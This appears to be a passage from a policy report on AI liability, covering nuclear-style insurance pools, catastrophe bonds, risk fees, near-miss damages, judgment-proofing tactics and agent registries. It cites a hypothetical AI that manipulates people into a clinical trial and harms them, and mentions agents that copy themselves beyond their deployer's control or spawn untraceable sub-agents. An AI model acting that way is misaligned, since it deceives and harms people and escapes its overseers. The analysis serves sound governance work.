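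The developer also has little financial reason to test the update more carefully, apart from the risk of losing customers. If it were liable for the remaining $4.8 billion and the update had a 1% chance of failing, better testing could reduce its expected liability by up to $48 million. The deployers can't influence this risk, since none of them can inspect or delay the release. The case for extended liability is therefore especially strong when the developer controls the common cause, because the loss, though still correlated, would fall on a company that could prevent it and pay for it.

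### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the American nuclear industry has to pay for an accident. At first, the act combined private insurance with a government promise to pay some of the losses beyond it. Congress added a pool of payments from the whole industry in 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts for an accident at a large reactor:

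| Source of money | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million |
| Any further compensation | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The owners pay into the pool only after an accident has used up the private insurance. The private and pooled money together comes to about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. Victims might have to wait for some of it, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

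In return for the limit, reactor owners take on all liability for damage to the public, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, owners also give up most of their legal defences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site at about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the $500 million in cover.

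No accident has yet used up the private insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

### Whether the liability limit is a subsidy

Critics argue that the limit subsidises nuclear power because owners don't have to pay for the worst accidents or insure against them. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Victims would have to ask Congress for the remaining $42 billion or more.

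The pool further weakens the incentive to be careful. If one reactor causes an accident that uses up the pool, its owner pays about $166 million for that reactor, the same amount owed for every other reactor in the country and about 1% of the total payout. The owner would also lose a valuable power plant, which is probably a much stronger incentive.

Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims money they might never get from an ordinary lawsuit. A utility worth $10 billion could not pay $90 billion with or without a legal limit, and victims would get more from the pool than from the utility's bankruptcy. Pooling also gives every owner a reason to watch the others, because an accident anywhere could cost them all money.

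Both sides are partly right, because the system compensates victims better than bankruptcy would but lets the owner responsible for an accident pay less than a wealthy owner would under unlimited liability. The industry still considers the limit essential for building any new reactor, which suggests that it is worth a lot to owners. The size of the subsidy is hard to estimate because it depends on the odds of accidents that have never happened in the United States.

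Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the nuclear system as a precedent for AI, though not as a full substitute for regulation. A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. To raise $15 billion, five developers would each have to pay $3 billion. The payments might come due just as the disaster drove away their customers and investors, and one flaw in a widely used technique could affect several developers at once.

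### Catastrophe bonds and mutual insurance

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors before a disaster. The money sits in a trust, and the investors earn a high rate of interest for putting it at risk. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. This avoids the risk of an insurer going bankrupt, and financial markets have much more capital than insurers do.

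The bonds are expensive because the full sum has to be in the trust from the start. They supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Reti and Weil propose using these bonds for extreme AI risks, which could also reveal how dangerous investors think a developer is. But investors know much less than the developer, so they would still need the same audits and technical tests as an insurer.

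Catastrophe bonds fund compensation better than they deter harm. Suppose precautions reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.04%, which is worth $60 million a year to society. If the developer has issued a $1 billion bond, the precautions reduce investors' expected loss by only $600,000 a year. The developer can expect to save about that much in interest if investors can see the precautions, and nothing if they can't.

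Trout prefers that a mutual insure developers, which could deter more because its members would watch one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also describes a rule that would have a similar effect by making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. Neither arrangement could cover a disaster that cost more than the industry's combined wealth.

### A public backstop with a price

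The government may end up paying for a disaster whether or not it has promised to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and stopped large construction projects until the federal government intervened. Congress then created a temporary programme to share terrorism losses with insurers, and has repeatedly extended it. There is some evidence that the programme has caused moral hazard, because it works as a straightforward subsidy.

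*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the same concern about AI. If the state pays for disasters, companies keep the profits and the public bears the losses. Few scholars support fully state-funded schemes, except where a government is closely involved in creating the risk or benefits directly from it.

Trout tries to avoid this by charging developers for the risk. Anyone who trained a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. With the $100 billion disaster above, precautions would cut the fee from $100 million to $40 million, so the developer would save $60 million, the full value of the precautions to society. The old nuclear indemnity fees did not reward precautions, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

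To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. It would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If most of the others answer honestly, each respondent earns the most by being honest too. Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Some of the fee money would go to safety research, with larger public contributions for projects that several developers chose to support.

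Like Chen's charges for single actions, the fee could deter harm even if nobody could pay for the disaster, because the company pays in advance. Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof against human extinction, and for such risks the fee is really a tax. The survey is the weak point, because honest experts can all be wrong and there is no record of past disasters to check their answers against. Trout calls for more tests of the method.

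### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when a developer's system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. The developer would compensate those people and pay for the risk that a similar system might deceive people on a far larger scale.

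If there are N near misses for every catastrophe that would cause harm H, the punitive damages for each near miss should be

H/N.

Over time, the developer then expects to pay the full cost of the catastrophic risk. For a $1 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 near misses, the damages would be $1 billion each, which a large developer could pay. With only 10, they would be $100 billion each. If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion for one accident, damages from 1,000 near misses could cover a $20 trillion catastrophe, but damages from 10 could cover only a $200 billion one.

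Trout doubts that courts could make this use of punitive damages work. It would be new and might be unconstitutional. Related smaller harms might be hard to find, and juries would have to guess at the size of the larger risk. Developers might conclude that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research.

Developers could also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and replies that courts should base the damages largely on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right test in principle, but courts would have to measure that reduction, which researchers can't yet do.

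Near-miss damages are purely a deterrent. The money goes to the victims of the smaller accident, or wherever the law directs it, and nobody saves it for a later catastrophe. Weil also concedes that the method fails if a dangerous system gives few warnings. In that case, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

### Permissions that no bond could justify

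Suppose a developer offered a $20 billion bond in return for letting its agent run a national power grid without human approval, and the worst failure could cost $1 trillion. The bond would cover 2% of that loss. Accepting such bonds would limit the permission to companies rich enough to post them, while the public would still bear almost all of the risk.

Ability to pay is also the wrong test for allowing an agent to help people make biological weapons or to copy itself to computers its deployer can't control. The possible harm has no practical upper limit, nobody knows how likely it is, and no payment could undo it. Ordinary deployers don't need either permission, so the law can forbid both. A fee or punitive damages might still discourage developers from building systems that can do these things, but paying should not give anyone the right to use the systems in these ways.

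Running a power grid is different because an agent might do it well, and people would benefit. A licence suits this kind of permission better than a ban. The regulator could require tests, a way for people to take back control, and limits on how much of the grid one agent could affect. It would know little more than insurers about the odds of disaster, but it wouldn't have to set a price based on them. It could refuse a licence until the applicant produced better evidence. The drawback is that useful projects may never happen, and Weil believes that safety rules almost entirely stifled nuclear power.

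Nuclear law already requires both a licence and financial backing. A reactor owner must have insurance, but no amount of insurance replaces a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The money pays for accidents that the safety rules fail to prevent.

A licence could also limit how many firms a developer exposes at once to failures with a common cause. In the earlier example, a faulty update cost 10,000 firms $1 million each. If the developer had to release the update to 100 firms first and wait for problems to appear, a failure that showed up in that group would cost $100 million, which private insurers could cover, instead of $10 billion.

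## Where the risk goes when a requirement is avoided or set too low

In the 1990s, accidents involving taxis and hire cars in New York City rose by 41%, and many victims could not collect the damages courts awarded them. One man who was disabled for life won $3.2 million from a jury but settled for $132,000. A blind pencil seller collected $10,000 of a $1 million award. Most of the city's 12,000 taxis carried very little insurance, although many owners were far from poor. Each taxi needed a medallion, a licence worth about $275,000, but owners borrowed against their medallions until there was little left for victims to seize. They also divided large fleets into companies with two or three taxis each.

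In *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, Che and Spier (2005) use the example of taxis to explain how a firm can make itself unable to pay. AI deployers could use the same methods. A regulator's records might then show funds behind every agent even though victims still bore most of the losses.

### Borrowing so that lenders come before victims

A lender with a secured loan has first claim on particular assets if the borrower fails. In Che and Spier's example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, which keeps its value, and the taxi earns another $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 20%, but the entrepreneur can reduce it to 10% by making an effort that they would pay up to $18 to avoid. The effort is worthwhile for society because it reduces expected harm by $100.

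If the loan is secured on the medallion, the lender takes the medallion after an accident and the victim gets the $200. The owner then has $200 to lose, so taking care saves $20. But the owner can do better by borrowing $500 against the medallion and the earnings together, then spending or hiding the extra $200. After an accident, the lender takes everything, leaving nothing for the victim.

Paying victims before lenders removes the reason for this extra borrowing. It also makes the original loan riskier, so the lender charges about 11% interest. The owner then has only $167 to lose, which is too little to make taking care worthwhile. Making the lender liable for the victim's loss increases the interest further.

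| Arrangement | What the owner can lose in an accident | Saving from care | Does $18 of care pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender comes first for $300 | $200 | $20 | Yes |
| Lender comes first for $500 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Victim comes before the lender | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Lender is liable for the victim's loss | $100 | $10 | No |

Che and Spier's solution is to let lenders come first only for the $300 that the business needs. Any further loan ranks behind victims, so the owner borrows $300 and takes care. In this example, victims recover less from each accident than if they always came first, but they suffer half as many accidents, so their expected uncompensated loss is $80 instead of $100. The result depends on a narrow margin, however. If care cost $16, the owner would take care even with victims first in line, and victims would then bear only $50.

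A software company can borrow against future payments from its customers instead of a medallion. Suppose a firm with $2.5 million in assets, just enough to make care worthwhile in the worked example, borrows $2.3 million against them and pays the cash to its shareholders. Its balance sheet still lists $2.5 million in assets, but victims can reach only $200,000. The firm's yearly saving from taking care falls from $15,000 to $1,200. An asset requirement therefore has to count only what remains after secured debts, and somebody has to keep checking that amount.

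Che and Spier's limit also requires a regulator to estimate how much borrowing a business needs. They think a reasonable estimate is enough if it doesn't depend on how much the firm actually borrows. The estimate is easier to make for a taxi, whose medallion has a market price, than for a software company. If the regulator sets the limit too low, useful firms will pay more for credit.

### One business split into ten companies

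Suppose a company runs ten agents, each on a separate job. Each job has a 1% yearly chance of causing strangers a $1 million loss, and spending $3,000 a year on care would reduce that chance to 0.4%. The law requires a cash bond of $100,000 per job, so the company posts $1 million. Because one accident could use up the whole bond, care reduces the company's expected loss by about $6,000 a year per job. That is more than the $3,000 cost, so the company takes care.

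The owner then moves each job into its own company with its own $100,000 bond. The agents do the same work and the bonds still total $1 million, but one accident now costs the owner at most $100,000. Care now saves the owner $600 per job, which is less than it costs, so the owner stops paying for it.

| | One company with a $1 million bond | Ten companies with $100,000 bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after one accident | $1 million | $100,000 |
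| Expected harm per year | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm that victims bear | Almost none | $90,000 |

Splitting the business hurts the victims of separate accidents. If a faulty model update caused all ten accidents at once, victims would receive $1 million towards $10 million of harm whether or not the business was split.

This loophole exists because the required sum depends on the number of jobs. A rule based on the largest loss that one agent could cause would require $1 million from each company, so splitting the business would raise the total to $10 million. But an independent firm with one job would also need $1 million. Insurance would make this easier, since $1 million of cover would cost a careful firm about $4,000 a year at a fair price.

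A regulator could instead treat companies with the same owner as one business. That would spare independent firms, but the regulator would have to find out who owned each company, and owners could register companies in other people's names.

Splitting a business adds costs, such as those of separate accounts and contracts. In *The Death of Liability*, LoPucki (1996) predicted that computers would lower these costs enough for even large companies to shield their assets routinely, making liability mostly symbolic. That has not happened to the largest AI developers, which still pay settlements, but a small deployer can set up another company quite cheaply.

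### People who are not worth suing

Many deployers are individuals. Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that most Americans are judgment-proof against serious claims, mainly because of legal protections rather than poverty. Federal law protects at least 75% of a worker's wages from most creditors. Other rules protect retirement savings and some or all of a home's value. Bankruptcy can cancel much of any remaining debt from an accident.

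Small claims often go unpursued even when the defendant could pay, because lawyers who take a third of the award will rarely accept a claim below about $5,000. A person with $20,000 that a court could reach therefore has little to fear from a $3,000 claim. Gilles cites an estimate that personal liability cost $84 billion in 2003, and that uninsured and underinsured people paid only 2% of that out of their own assets.

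Anyone with a computer can run an agent at home. If an agent lost a hundred strangers $3,000 each, the total harm would be $300,000, but its owner might never face a lawsuit unless the victims could sue together.

Gilles suggests removing these legal protections from people who break compulsory insurance laws. Someone with a house and a pension would then have a strong reason to insure. But a family could lose its home after an uninsured accident, and the threat would have little effect on someone with no home or savings.

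### Minimums that stay low

LoPucki describes a political conflict behind financial requirements, in which Americans don't want businesses to operate if they can't pay for the harm they cause, but also don't want to exclude people of modest means. The usual compromise, as in car insurance, is a low minimum with weak enforcement. In 1982, 28 states required liability insurance, and none required more than $25,000 of cover per injured person. When Gilles wrote in 2006, typical minimums were still $20,000 to $25,000, although consumer prices had roughly doubled.

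Enforcement is also unpopular. Almost 30% of California's drivers were uninsured in the mid-1990s, yet voters rejected a package of reforms that would have required proof of insurance to register a car.

A similar minimum for agents would achieve little. Suppose the firm with $200,000 had to buy $100,000 of cover. After the $5 million accident, victims would collect about $300,000 and bear the other $4.7 million. Even if the insurer fully rewarded care, spending $15,000 on care would save the firm only about $1,800 a year.

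Lawmakers could base the minimum on the damage that an agent's permissions allow and raise it automatically with prices. Gilles warns that much higher minimums for drivers would lead more people to break the law and create pressure to subsidise premiums, which would give risky drivers less reason to be careful. Better checks can reduce evasion. After Utah required insurers to notify the state when a driver's cover lapsed, the share of uninsured drivers reportedly fell from 23% to 9%.

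### Policies and contracts that leave victims unpaid

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to care whether its compulsory policy would ever pay out. LoPucki points out that the firm and its insurer would both prefer a cheap policy that covered almost nothing, provided it satisfied the law. He cites a 1993 warning that insurance agents might be selling taxi drivers inexpensive personal policies instead of the commercial cover they needed. As more insurance policies exclude AI, a deployer could have a valid insurance certificate for a policy that doesn't cover its AI agent.

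The law can protect victims by setting minimum policy terms and making insurers pay even if a client lied. Honest clients would then pay part of the cost of such lies through higher premiums. The regulator also has to check that insurers are solvent, because clients with no assets to protect won't.

Contracts can also make a bond useless. A deployer could post $1 million and then limit each customer's claims to a year's fees, a limit developers already use. Customers would bear any losses above that limit, while most of the bond remained unspent. Lawmakers could forbid limits below the required sum, but this would raise prices for customers who would rather take the risk in return for a discount.

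Strangers harmed by a company keep their full claims against it, but they can't bargain for extra protection the way banks do. LoPucki notes that banks routinely ask the owners of small companies to guarantee loans personally.

### Agents without a reachable owner

The remedies so far require a person or company that a court can find. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Pearson, 2026) considers agents whose actions nobody can usefully trace to such a person or company. Someone might release an agent on purpose or die while it is still running. The owner might be in North Korea or might be a shell company with no money. An agent might start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last one to the person who launched the first.

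Pearson asks, as a thought experiment rather than a recommendation, whether requiring these agents to hold their own money would make them behave better. The requirement could work only if an agent kept the same identity over time, valued money and could lose it through the courts. At present, agents can't legally own assets. Their identity is also hard to define because an agent is a program that calls a model, and anyone running it can copy the program or switch models.

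The law could create a company for the agent to act through. Pearson mainly worries that the company would pay for the harm while whatever made the decision kept operating elsewhere. An agent could abandon the company after an accident or spread its work across many companies. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib reply that AT&T doesn't deal with customers through millions of subsidiaries because doing so would hamper its business. Pearson doubts that the same burden would stop an agent with no complex organisation to run.

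Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe proposals for companies run by agents that governments in Argentina and Delaware are already considering, and warn that people could use these companies to escape liability. A deployer could put its riskiest work into such a company with few assets, much as New York's taxi owners did with their small companies.

Pearson concludes that holding capital might make a mostly well-behaved agent more cautious but probably wouldn't restrain a malicious one. Compensation is a more dependable benefit, since a regulator can check whether the money exists and whether a court can reach it. Pearson compares this to maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship even if its owner is bankrupt or unknown.

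A bond could work in a similar way if a bank or surety company under the court's jurisdiction held the money, because the court could order payment without finding the agent's owner. But according to LoPucki, sureties charge only about 1% of a bond's value because clients first either prove that they can repay it or hand over collateral. A surety with nobody to pursue for repayment would probably demand the full sum in cash.

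Someone would also have to stop the agent once claims had used up the bond. Courts and sureties don't control the agent's access to computers, payment systems or data, so they would need help from the companies that do.

### Registering agents

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, Hadfield (2024) proposed that agents doing business on their own should have to register, as companies do. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers check whether a new worker may legally work. In one version, the registration would name a person or business responsible for everything the agent does. Another would let victims sue the agent itself, which would then need enough assets to pay damages.

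A regulator could also effectively shut down an agent by cancelling its registration. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains that an agent would quickly lose its economic value if others had to refuse to deal with it. This would solve part of the enforcement problem, since the regulator could suspend an agent when its bond ran out.

Registration lets victims find out whom to sue, but not whether that person can pay. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, would not let an agent hold a wallet or make transactions until the responsible party proves that it has financial backing suited to the agent's permitted activities.

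Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a voluntary system that needs no new law. Each agent would carry an identifier, like a licence plate, that a registry could link to the responsible person without revealing that person's name in every transaction. The agent's profile would list the models it uses, who it acts for and what it may do. The standard profile does not include proof of insurance or a bond, though a registry could add it.

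The system also lets each business decide how much to check. This is sensible for a small purchase but too weak for a financial requirement, because a business that skips the check saves time while strangers bear the risk.

Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a three-tier registry, with limited liability as an incentive to join. Courts could still set that protection aside in some cases. The incentive might bring in deployers who would otherwise stay hidden, but victims would bear any loss above the limit unless the deployer were required to have other backing to cover it.

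### Checks before an agent can act

Banks, platforms and tool providers could check for financial backing before giving an agent access. A bank could ask for proof before letting an agent make large payments, and a host such as Railway could do the same before issuing a token that can delete live data. They would need to check how much money remained, because earlier claims might have used up the bond.

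Payment networks, technology providers and banks are already building systems that let agents make payments, according to a paper from GLEIF (2026), a foundation that supports a worldwide system of company identifiers. Including a check for backing now would probably be easier than adding one after millions of agents are using these systems.

To make sure platforms check, a law could hold them liable for harm caused by any unbacked agent they serve. The careless firm in the worked example causes $50,000 of expected harm a year, which is probably far more than a platform earns from such a small customer. The platform would therefore have a strong reason to demand proof of insurance. It might also refuse harmless customers who couldn't afford a policy, and a few large platforms would gain considerable power over who can run an agent.

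Checks also take people's time and reduce their privacy. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu note that people may have to prove they are not agents, and that central registries could expose sensitive information. They favour collecting little data and using stricter checks only for more consequential actions.

Some deployers would avoid the checks by using stolen credentials, running models on their own computers or moving to a provider in another country. Pearson compares this with banking, where very high capital requirements would push lending towards less regulated firms. Shipping is another example. In a blog post in *The Algorithmic Eye*, Hooper cites estimates of several hundred to more than a thousand "shadow fleet" tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often with poor insurance and hidden owners. Anyone harmed by a business that has left the regulated system may have nobody to claim compensation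 from.

A government could apply the same requirement to foreign providers that sell to its residents, though honest foreign firms would then have to prove their backing in every country that required it. Pearson adds that even hidden agents need computing power, hardware and energy, which mostly come from ordinary markets. If those sellers refused unregistered agents, working outside the system would become more expensive, though still possible.

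Very strict payment rules could make evasion worse. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that agents might turn to cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse and nobody has to check identities. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This could keep an ordinary agent from leaving the regulated payment system on its own, but it would not stop a deployer who wanted to evade the rules.

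### A fund for unpaid victims

Some victims will remain unpaid under any of these rules. Gilles writes that every American state set up a compensation programme for crime victims, whose attackers usually have little money. Criminal fines typically fund these programmes. A similar fund for people harmed by agents could pay whatever the deployer, its insurer and its bond did not.

Such a fund would not weaken deterrence if it compensated only strangers and paid only what the deployer could not. The firm with $200,000 would expect to pay the same damages whether a fund or the victims bore the other $4.8 million of the loss. The fund would have to recover what it could from the deployer, so that nobody gained by leaving the fund to pay. Michigan's old fund for leaking fuel tanks, by contrast, also paid for owners who could have bought insurance or covered some of the cost themselves.

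A fund that compensates customers could weaken deterrence, because customers who expect it to cover their losses would no longer demand lower prices from careless firms.

A fund also works much better alongside a financial requirement than in place of one. If 1,000 careless firms like the one in the example had no other backing, unpaid harm would average $48 million a year. An equal levy would cost each firm $48,000, more than its agent earns. If 950 of the firms instead bought full insurance and took care, while 50 evaded the requirement, unpaid harm would average $2.4 million a year. A levy on the 950 insured firms would then cost each about $2,500 a year, a quarter of the $10,000 it makes from careful deployment. Each additional firm that evaded the requirement would add just over $50 to every complying firm's levy.
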